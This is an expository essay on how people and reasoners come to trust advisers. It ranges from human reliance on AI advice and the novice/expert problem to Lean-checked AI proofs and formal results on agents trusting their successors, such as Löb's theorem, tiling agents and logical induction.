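Early research on whether people prefer human or machine advice gave contradictory results. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues described "algorithm aversion," in which people relied less on an algorithm than on human judgment, even when the algorithm did better. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and her colleagues reported the opposite, "algorithm appreciation." *Guidance Source Matters (2025)* cites six studies in which people relied more on human partners and three in which they relied more on machines. Dietvorst's and Logg's studies predate ChatGPT, and people who distrusted a statistical forecasting tool in 2015 might feel differently about an assistant they now use every day.

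More recent work suggests that people move about as far toward advice from an AI as toward advice from a human expert. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI (2026)*, 69 participants made 32 forecasts each. When they had one source of advice, they gave a weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert. The study could easily have missed a moderate preference for either source, because the sample is small and another method in the same study puts the weight on the human expert at 0.55, with a margin of error from 0.37 to 0.71. But 0.41 and 0.44 are close to the average of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found in the earlier research.

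How much people say they trust AI is a poor guide to what they do with its advice. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgments about as much after hearing from either. Conversely, some people say they trust a system and then don't use it.

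People can rely on AI too little. *Do People Follow AI Advice? (2026)* reports an experiment on how to invest a pension. Most participants moved in the direction the AI recommended, but they still gave considerable weight to their first choice and often made further changes that the AI had not suggested. Such caution can make people less accurate, as in the dot experiments, where participants knew that their advisers were artificial. In the first experiment, participants with the more accurate adviser finished 6 percentage points below the adviser's accuracy, so they would have done better to copy it. If they had used the advice ideally, they would have finished about 6 points above it. Disclosing the adviser's record reduced the shortfall only to 4 points.

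People can also rely on AI too much, as some participants did in the same experiments. When the adviser was 20 points less accurate, its advice did not change participants' accuracy overall. But the third of participants who used advice worst became 4 points less accurate, while the third who used it best gained 7 points. The best users could gain because even a poor adviser is sometimes right when the participant is wrong, and the adviser's confidence helped them tell when.

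Under-reliance and over-reliance may both happen because people adjust too little for the quality of the advice. *Discretion in the Loop (2025)* cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people rely too much on an algorithm when their own knowledge is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* cites a 2026 study in which the weight people gave an algorithm's forecast changed only weakly with how informative it was. Someone who gives every adviser a weight of about 0.4 will rely too little on one who deserves 0.8 and too much on one who deserves 0.1. General advice to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would correct one of these errors and worsen the other.

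Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly when an algorithm gets something wrong, especially if the task looks easy. Losing trust over an easy mistake is usually sensible with a human adviser, since an accountant who cannot add is unlikely to be good at tax law. It is riskier with AI, because a system may fail at something a child can do and still excel at something few adults can. A user who stops listening after one silly mistake may miss good advice on harder questions, while a user who sees the system solve a hard problem may wrongly assume that it can be trusted with easy ones.

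## How do arguments, records and institutions stand in for checking?

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether an old bridge is safe, and the mayor who has to decide whether to close it knows no engineering. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks Hardwig was too pessimistic in describing a layperson's reliance on an expert as blind. The mayor lacks the engineers' reasons, but she can have her own reasons for thinking that one of them has the better case. Goldman names five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts (including the experts' degrees), the experts' interests, and their track records.

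### Where each kind of evidence fails

The mayor can seldom judge an engineer's argument directly, because only an engineer can assess many of its premises. But she may notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign that the first knows more. It is a weak sign, since well-coached witnesses also answer quickly and smoothly, and an expert who is right may not bother with a silly objection.

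Agreement from eight more engineers supports the first engineer's conclusion only if they would have been less likely to agree with him had he been wrong. A guru's followers believe whatever he believes, true or false, so their agreement adds no evidence. Goldman concludes that a novice who knew how creationists and evolutionary scientists form their beliefs should not side with the creationists merely because there were more of them.

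An engineering degree means that established engineers judged that the candidate had mastered their methods and accepted what they regard as the basic facts. Credentials are therefore another form of agreement among experts, and they are only as reliable as the field that grants them. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals' credentials far exceed their demonstrated expertise.

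Interests are often easier to discover. In a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap if companies mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Knowing about interests doesn't help the mayor choose if both engineers have them, and she would find it hard to detect a bias that the whole profession shares.

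Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, but the mayor would not be a novice if she could tell whether an engineer's past answers were right. He replies that a question can be beyond novices at one time and easy for them later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. This is less help to the mayor, because bridges seldom fall and she doesn't want to wait to see whether this one does.

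*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* grants that Goldman had very good reasons for telling novices to assess the experts instead of the issue, but recommends giving up on the problem. Giving up seems premature when experts have track records, because a novice can work out how much evidence a track record provides.

### Learning from a record

Suppose you know nothing about a source, and treat every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is called a uniform prior. If the source then gets s answers right out of n, its expected reliability is

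(s + 1)/(n + 2).

A source that gets 18 out of 20 answers right has an expected reliability of 19/22, or about 0.86. This is a little below its score of 0.90 because the prior counts as one extra right answer and one extra wrong one. There is still about a 7% chance that the source's true reliability is below 0.75. With 180 right out of 200, the expected reliability rises to about 0.90 and that chance falls almost to zero.

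Records are much less useful for establishing very high reliability. Starting from a uniform prior, a source needs 998 correct answers in a row before its expected error rate falls to one in a thousand. That prior may also be the wrong place to start. It treats a licensed engineer as just as likely to do worse than a coin flip as to do better, and most people already know that the engineer will probably do better.

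A record can also mislead because of how people come to hear about it. Someone who guesses the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions has about one chance in 5,000 of getting at least 18 right. If 5,000 stock tipsters all guess, one of them will probably have such a record, and he will advertise it. To judge his record, customers need to know how many tipsters started out.

Pozzi's *From Individual Trust to Collective Knowledge* simulates groups whose members keep track of their sources. Each agent could investigate a problem itself, keep its current belief or adopt another agent's, and it became more likely to repeat whatever it had rewarded before. In stable groups of 100, an average of 24% of agents ended up with the right answer when they rewarded sources regardless of accuracy, compared with 85% when they rewarded only accurate sources. The gain was smaller when newcomers kept replacing old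 members, because the group lost track of who was reliable. But the simulation assumes that agents can tell when a source was accurate, and in practice people often can't.

### Trusting those who agree with you

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) uses the term "outcome-based strategy" for rating a source by how its answers turn out. A hearer who never learns the outcomes can instead use a belief-based strategy, rating the source by how well its claims fit what she already thinks. If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, you will probably become slightly less sure that it is round and trust the stranger much less.

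Suppose you give a claim a credence of 0.1, and a source asserts it. You think the source is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or to be flipping a coin. There are four ways the assertion could have come about:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Source is 90% accurate | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 |
| Source flips a coin | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 |

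The four numbers add up to 0.34. The cases where the claim is true make up 0.07 of that total, so your credence in the claim should rise from 0.1 to 0.07/0.34, or 0.21. The cases where the source is accurate make up 0.09, so your credence that the source is accurate should fall from 0.5 to 0.09/0.34, or 0.26.

This is rational, but it has awkward results if the claim is true. You trust a source less because it told you the truth. If it next tells you something on which you have no opinion, your credence will rise from 50% to only 61%, when it would previously have risen to 70%. Your trust in a similar source that had wrongly denied the claim would have risen from 0.5 to 0.62. Someone who began with a credence of 0.9 in the claim would trust the first source more after hearing the same assertion, so the two of you would disagree about whom to believe as well as about the claim.

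More evidence should eventually correct the mistake. Suppose the source investigates afresh each time and keeps reporting that the claim is true. An accurate source would do this if the claim were true, but a coin-flipper would soon contradict itself. Someone who keeps track of all four possibilities will therefore start to trust the source again, but people are unlikely to manage that much bookkeeping. A simpler method, from an influential model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, updates belief and trust separately after each report. It calculates the new credence with the multiplicative rule that Easwaran and colleagues proposed for peers, using the source's expected reliability in place of the peer's credence. The table compares the two methods for this example.

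| Reports so far | Credence in claim, full method | Trust in source, full method | Credence in claim, simpler method | Trust in source, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

A hearer who uses the full method thinks the claim is more likely true than false after four reports. With the simpler method she needs nine, and by then she gives almost no weight to what the source says.

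Entire groups can get stuck in this way. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents who used Olsson's method, with evidence that was right about two-thirds of the time. Agents who talked to each other and adjusted their trust approached the truth quickly at first, but agents whose trust stayed fixed later overtook them. In some runs the network split permanently into two camps with opposite beliefs, even though no agent had a motive to prefer either belief. An agent could come to regard a source as less accurate than a coin flip, and then treat its support for a claim as a reason to reject the claim.

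Adjusting trust did help in other simulations by the same group, in which the agents began with some accurate knowledge. The method therefore seems best suited to people who, unlike the mayor, already know a good deal about the subject.

### Judging an argument

A hearer can also ask for the source's reasons. If she follows the argument and sees that it works, it no longer matters much who gave it. This is useful because judging an argument is often easier than finding one.

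A standard example is 3-SAT, a problem in which you have a long list of conditions, each about three on-off switches, and must find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies them all. With 30 switches there are more than a billion settings to try. But if someone hands you a setting that works, you can confirm it by reading through the list once. (If they tell you instead that no setting works, there may be no short way to check.)

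Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory, as summarised in Institut Jean Nicod's *MERCIER Hugo*, is that human reason evolved to serve social ends, in particular justifying oneself and arguing with others. If so, people should judge their own arguments more leniently than other people's. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested this in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems, explained their answers, and then judged explanations that supposedly came from someone else. One of these was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when their answer had been wrong.

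The theory also implies that people should reason better when they argue in a group. The usual test is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and you have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

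In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a puzzle of this kind to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If groups had simply adopted the answer of any member who could solve it alone, about 40% would have succeeded, though this estimate is rough because there were so few participants. Discussion apparently helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone. In a 2014 study, Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier found that arguments explained the success of such groups better than the confidence of the members who were right did.

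Argument works unusually well on these puzzles. Once someone points out what a vowel behind the 7 would mean, everyone can see that the point is correct without taking any premise on trust. The mayor can't do this with the engineers' arguments, because they depend on facts about steel that she can't assess. On political questions, there may be no argument that everyone would recognise as decisive, and discussion among people who already lean the same way often pushes them further that way.

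### How mathematicians come to accept a proof

A complete mathematical proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, so mathematics should be the easiest field in which to replace trust with argument. But few people check a long proof, and small chances of error add up over its steps, as they do over the contributions to a joint article. According to Fortune (2026), a great proof can run to hundreds of pages and take months of explanation before experts trust it. Most mathematicians who use such a result rely on the referees, the prover's reputation, and the fact that nobody has found a mistake.

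When no one has found an error in a proof, how much that tells us depends on who has looked. In August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar's 102-page attempt to settle P versus NP, the central open problem of complexity theory, leaked onto a blog. *The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd* recounts that readers found what still seem to be all its major flaws in under two weeks. László Babai's fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure went 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error, which Babai soon repaired.

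Referees could not fully check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales announced the proof in 1998. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005. Hales was dissatisfied with 99% and organised a team to write out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check, which they finished in 2014.

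Mathematicians have disagreed over whether Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist in Kyoto, proved the abc conjecture. For whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c, the conjecture limits how often all three can be built from high powers of small primes. Mochizuki posted a proof of more than 500 pages in 2012, using a theory he had invented. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him and concluded that one step had a gap they saw no way to fill. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. His own institute's journal published the proof in 2021. He was its chief editor and had to stand aside from the decision. Most number theorists elsewhere remained unconvinced.

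An outsider could not follow the arguments and could learn little from credentials, since both sides had excellent ones. The journal's approval was weaker evidence than usual because the journal was connected to the author. The most useful evidence was probably that, nine years later, mathematicians outside a small circle could not reconstruct the proof in their own terms. If several of them had done so, the referees' verdict would hardly have mattered.

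### Proofs that a machine has checked

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The reader then doesn't have to trust the AI model that wrote the proof, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. This matters especially for AI systems because, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has observed, they risk no reputation by being wrong. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and a Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in it.

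The 3-SAT result of October 2026 is a good test of what a machine check of a proof can replace. Since 1999, researchers had worked with the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that each added variable multiplies the time needed to solve 3-SAT by at least some fixed factor. More than 800 papers assumed it or a stronger version. On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations with Lean proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The site that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts."

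Nobody can confirm the result by running the algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. The proof is therefore the only reason to believe that the algorithm is faster than brute force on inputs that large.

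A reader who relies on the Lean check still has to trust the checker, since a bug in its kernel could let a false proof through. This risk is small because the kernel is short and widely used, and independently written programs can recheck the same proofs.

The reader also has to trust the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the Lean file. Lean confirms that the proof establishes this statement, but not that the statement means what people think. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0, so a formula that uses it may not have its usual meaning. If someone accidentally includes an assumption that nothing can satisfy, Lean will correctly accept a proof of any conclusion.

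OpenAI's paper and its Lean file state slightly different theorems. The paper gives a running time of 2^O(n log log n/√log n), while the Lean proof has (log log n)² in place of log log n. Szeider compared the formal statement with the intended result and found it correct for this weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Anthropic acknowledged that no machine had checked whether its Lean file matched its paper, and kept the file with the statement short so that readers could compare it with the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that instances of the models that wrote the proof had made the comparison, and copies of one model might share a misreading. An outside volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Both Lean proofs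 measured time on a theoretical machine instead of the ordinary computer in the papers. Carlos Toledo, another volunteer, reported in November that he had closed that gap for both proofs, using tools written with Claude.

Such gaps arise partly because people leave out whatever every reader can supply. In the blog post *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a short, well-known proof that relies on a simple calculation being fast. That the calculation is fast is so obvious that he hadn't mentioned it when he wrote up the proof himself, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean.

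Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary one of 18 pages. A specialist can read these proofs without knowing Lean, so they don't depend on the formal statement. They are less independent than they look, because all four researchers already knew that the hypothesis was false. Mazor and Pass also used ChatGPT extensively, although *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own. The two original discoveries are better evidence of independence, since each company's model found its algorithm on October 16 without using the other's.

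Two days after the announcements, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast." His conclusion seems right. He was well qualified to check the proof but relied on others, which is the kind of dependence Hardwig described. He knew of a Lean proof, a second company's paper and two follow-up proofs by people he could identify. OpenAI had also recruited Ryan Williams to examine the work, and Williams brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Novaknown reports that the three took no payment and asked readers not to treat their involvement as certification, presumably because outsiders easily mistake a famous person's involvement for confirmation that the work is correct.

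The matrix multiplication result shows why it can be a mistake to judge a source by whether it agrees with you. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ operations, and many researchers expected the best possible method to take about n². Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* describes how OpenAI's AI proved in November 2026 that the true exponent is 9/4. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers re-proved it. A mathematician who judged the system by his own expectations would have trusted it less for giving the right answer. Because the exponent was formalized in Lean, he could revise his expectations instead.

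A checked proof does not show that a theorem is new, or that the system that produced it will be right next time. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that the model had found solutions that others had already published.

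### When the answer key is wrong

Most fields have nothing like Lean, so researchers usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with an expert's. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists that would each take a world expert about a day or less. They converted the answers into hard-to-guess numbers and gave the problems to five AI agents. With internet access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3.

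Astra's score looked lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The physicists corrected these, and all of those answers from Astra proved right. The problem it did fail asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution involved wordplay in the question.

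The correction matters to anyone who uses the score as a track record. Starting from a uniform prior, 49 right out of 50 gives an expected reliability of 0.96. If three of those answers had stayed marked wrong, the figure would have been 0.90, and the reader would have blamed Astra for the experts' mistakes. Errors in the answer key matter more as a system improves, because they make up a growing share of its apparent failures. Someone who is sure the key is right will mistake a superior system for an unreliable one, just as the hearer who rated a source by her own beliefs did.

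But rechecking only the answers where the system and the key disagree is also biased. It can correct an answer that was wrongly marked as an error, but it can't uncover an error that the physicist and Astra both made. A fairer procedure would also have physicists re-derive a random sample of the answers where the two agreed, preferably without seeing either solution. By the paper's estimate, that would take an expert up to a day per problem, and a physicist from a neighboring specialty longer.

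## Can a reasoner prove that its equal is reliable?

Lean checks proofs one at a time. A formal guarantee would cover all of a reasoner's future proofs, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out such a guarantee when the reasoner uses the same proof system as you.

### Löb's theorem

A proof system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a computer can check every step of a proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so a system that includes arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs, such as "there is a proof of P."

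Call such a system S. Löb's theorem states that if S proves "if P is provable in S, then P," then S proves P.

According to Löb's theorem, a system S proves "if P is provable, then P" only for claims P that it can prove anyway. It does not prove this for claims it cannot settle, though one might expect a good system to do so. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P," and suppose S proves that if P is provable, then P.

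1. Suppose L is provable. Then S can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two facts S can prove P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
3. That is exactly what L states, so this is a proof of L.
4. Since L is provable, P follows from step 2.

S can carry out all four steps itself, so S proves P.

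Now let P be "0 = 1." If S proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1," it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system, meaning one that proves no contradictions, therefore cannot prove that conditional, so it cannot prove that everything it proves is true. It cannot even prove that it is consistent, a result Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### Approving a successor

Suppose a computer runs a chemical plant and takes an action only if it can prove in S that the action is safe. It could hand the plant over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. By Vinge's principle, it cannot list the successor's actions in advance, so it has to reason about them in general terms:

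1. The successor will take an action only if S proves that the action is safe.
2. If S proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The computer can establish step 1 by reading the successor's program, but Löb's theorem blocks step 2. If S proved step 2 for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including venting poison gas over the town. So as long as S is sound, the computer cannot use this reasoning to approve its successor or its own decisions for tomorrow, even though it will act at once on any proof of safety it finds today.

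Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 draft called *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to pass its properties on to its successors, so that those properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

The simplest repair is to add step 2 as an axiom. Let S₁ be the system S plus the axiom "everything S proves is true." A computer that uses S₁ can approve a successor that uses S, but not one that uses S₁, because Löb's theorem applies to S₁ as well. Approving a successor that uses S₁ takes a still stronger system, S₂, and so on. A computer that starts with S₁₀ can have ten generations of successors, and the last cannot approve anyone. Each generation may be faster and better at finding proofs than the one before, but it has fewer axioms and so a weaker system. In *Tiling Agents*, then, an agent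 can trust only a strictly weaker reasoning system, if trusting means proving that the other agent's conclusions will be true. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post, summarizes the result this way but goes on to dispute that definition of trust.

Researchers have looked for ways to keep the proofs without the descending ladder. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, has the agent prove that safety proofs will exist instead of proving safety directly. In the chemical plant, this would mean stopping at step 1. But it seems somebody still has to take step 2, perhaps an engineer who believes that S is sound.

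Löb's theorem can even help agents trust their equals. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a chain of agents that share one proof system and can continue, quit or explode. In some versions, a proof that continuing will go well is enough to make it go well. Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists, so the agents trust their successors. But the trust fails if an agent has to consider exploding before it can correctly estimate what continuing would bring. The post concludes that this is not a robust foundation. That seems right, because a program's trustworthiness should not depend on the order in which it searches for proofs.

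Unlimited self-trust would also cause trouble. In a puzzle Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter which day. Each day it can press the button or leave it to the next day's version of itself, which follows the same rule. If the agent could always prove that a later version would press the button, it would leave the job to that version, and every later version would do the same, so none of them would ever press it.

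In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with its own proof. Like Lean, this approach avoids the obstacle by checking each case as it arises, but it gives up the blanket approval that would have made checking unnecessary.

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a review of the early work, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on proofs. They studied proofs because the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected value, does not reflect Vinge's principle. Proof was the best formal model they had of reasoning about a successor in the abstract.

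### From proof to probability

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the most developed account of such reasoning. It deals with uncertainty that more thinking could remove. For example, someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a 7, although the definition of π determines the digit.

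Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents means the reasoner gives the claim a probability of 0.6. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. They give an algorithm that meets this standard and prove that many other good properties follow from it.

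One of these properties is self-trust. For a claim φ and a probability p, it says roughly that

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If a logical inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ, its credence in φ on that supposition is at least about 0.95, even if it now considers φ unlikely. This has the same "at least" form as Total Trust, with the reasoner's future self as the expert. It holds because the inductor's credences work as market prices. If you could buy φ for 60 cents today in just those cases where it will later cost more than 95 cents, you could sell it later and make at least 35 cents each time. Repeated chances like this would let your profits grow without limit, which a logical inductor's prices rule out.

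The theorem makes an exception for paradoxes. Let φ be the sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5." If the future self gives φ a probability of 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor should not defer to that probability, and it doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state the theorem with a blurred threshold. The inductor now assigns φ a very low probability if it is given that its future probability will be exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 if it is given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5.

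A logical inductor can also come to trust a proof system. If it starts from Peano arithmetic, it learns to be almost certain that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, however fast that length grows from day to day, as long as a computer can calculate it. It can learn the same about stronger systems, such as the set theory that most mathematicians use, provided they are consistent. It therefore doesn't have to limit its trust to ever weaker systems. An algorithm that assumed every system was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would do as well on this test, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent systems early, often long before anyone could find the contradiction. Gödel's theorem still rules out a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length, and the inductor never becomes certain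 of this, but it assigns a high probability to consistency in each case it might meet.

These guarantees hold only in the long run. The theorems give no useful limit on how long a logical inductor takes to learn to trust itself, and its early probabilities can be almost anything. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical." The algorithm also forms beliefs without making decisions.

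The self-trust theorem covers only the reasoner's own future, which is the most important gap for trust between equals. The trader could profit because both prices belonged to the same market. Another reasoner's probabilities are prices in a different market, and a trader can't buy in one and sell in the other. A logical inductor could presumably still learn that another reasoner is reliable by comparing the other's past answers with theorems proved later. But it would then be relying on a track record, as people do, and would need enough settled cases to learn from.

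### Trust as leaving someone alone

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications. An editor who could rewrite a reporter's article but would rather leave it alone trusts the reporter in this sense. If she would correct only the spelling, she trusts the reporter about everything else.

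Trust in this sense is quite different from believing what someone says. An editor who doesn't care what the newspaper prints trusts all her reporters by this definition, and an editor who thinks an article is half wrong but can't improve it trusts the reporter who wrote it. The definition suits an agent that can rewrite its own program, because the question there is whether the agent will keep its present design.

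The answer depends on how the agent makes decisions. Suppose a being called Omega, which predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you know the coin landed heads, paying just loses you $10, and most theories of rational choice imply that you should refuse. But before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). An agent that follows one of those theories would therefore want, before the toss, to modify its later self, which means it does not trust that self.

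Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in, so it pays Omega. Demski and colleagues prove three theorems about such agents.

The simplest approach covers an agent that chooses its whole policy, meaning its response to every possible situation, in one calculation. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks or what chips it runs on. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust. A powerful agent also couldn't work out all its future actions in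 advance.

A more realistic agent chooses each action when it needs to, unsure what it will choose in other situations. This uncertainty can lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-third chance that it presses green on the other occasion, red has the higher expected value, and it may end up with only $5, which would give it a reason to modify itself.

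The second theorem rules out such cases by assumption. If some other policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent must judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as the action it would take itself. In a fair world, an agent that meets this condition never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable," since the agent trusts its decisions only because they assumed that it thinks well of its own decisions.

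Their third theorem has the agent reason about how it decides. It covers only modifications that change a single decision and cannot force further modifications. The argument runs as follows:

1. Forcing yourself to take a certain action later is worth the same as merely pretending to do so and then taking that action anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best available combination of actions now and later.
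3. The best combination is worth no more than acting now and leaving your later self to pick its part of that combination.
4. Your later self will pick that part, because it will choose the best action by its own lights and the two choices do not conflict.

The agent therefore gains nothing by forcing the later choice. It needs to know how its later self will decide but not which action that self will choose, as Vinge's principle requires.

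Step 3 is the weak point. The agent must value "whatever turns out to be best" at least as highly as the best option itself, so it must already know how good that option is, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They say this assumption comes close to violating Vinge's principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, replaces the assumption with an error that shrinks on average as the agent learns. The proof also needs an agent that can reason about its own expectations without paradox. Logical induction helps with this, but an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are nearly arbitrary. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions only a "limited tiling result" for decision theories based on logical induction.

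Demski's follow-up, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the assumption that self-modifications are a separate class of actions with certain effects. Instead, every action has some chance, in the agent's own estimation, of disrupting its reasoning. This is more realistic, since people can seldom draw a sharp line between what will affect their judgment and what won't. Even staying up late or reading a persuasive book might affect it. Demski describes the paper as an incremental improvement.

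All three theorems in *Understanding Trust* concern one agent at different moments, with the same goals and starting beliefs. Two equals with different goals may have good reasons to modify each other even if both reason perfectly. Demski and colleagues hope to extend the approach to people who trust AI systems and to AI systems that let people correct them. In *Abram Demski*, an outline of research he supervises, Demski still refers to "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another. He also asks when a learner with limited computing power should come to trust a different one.

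### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them strictly:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know."
- A group of people trust the system if they all assume that it is accurate.
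- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts Gödel's argument to the task of deciding whether a computer program always finishes. For an AI system A, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes two inputs, a program P and a record of A at work. If the record is genuine and shows A concluding that P always finishes, G runs P on those same two inputs and gives a different answer from P's. Otherwise, G stops at once.

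If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs only programs that A has correctly certified. But A can never certify G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of A's certification. G would then have to return a different answer from the one it returns, which is impossible. So A has to return "don't know," even though anyone who trusts A can conclude that G always finishes.

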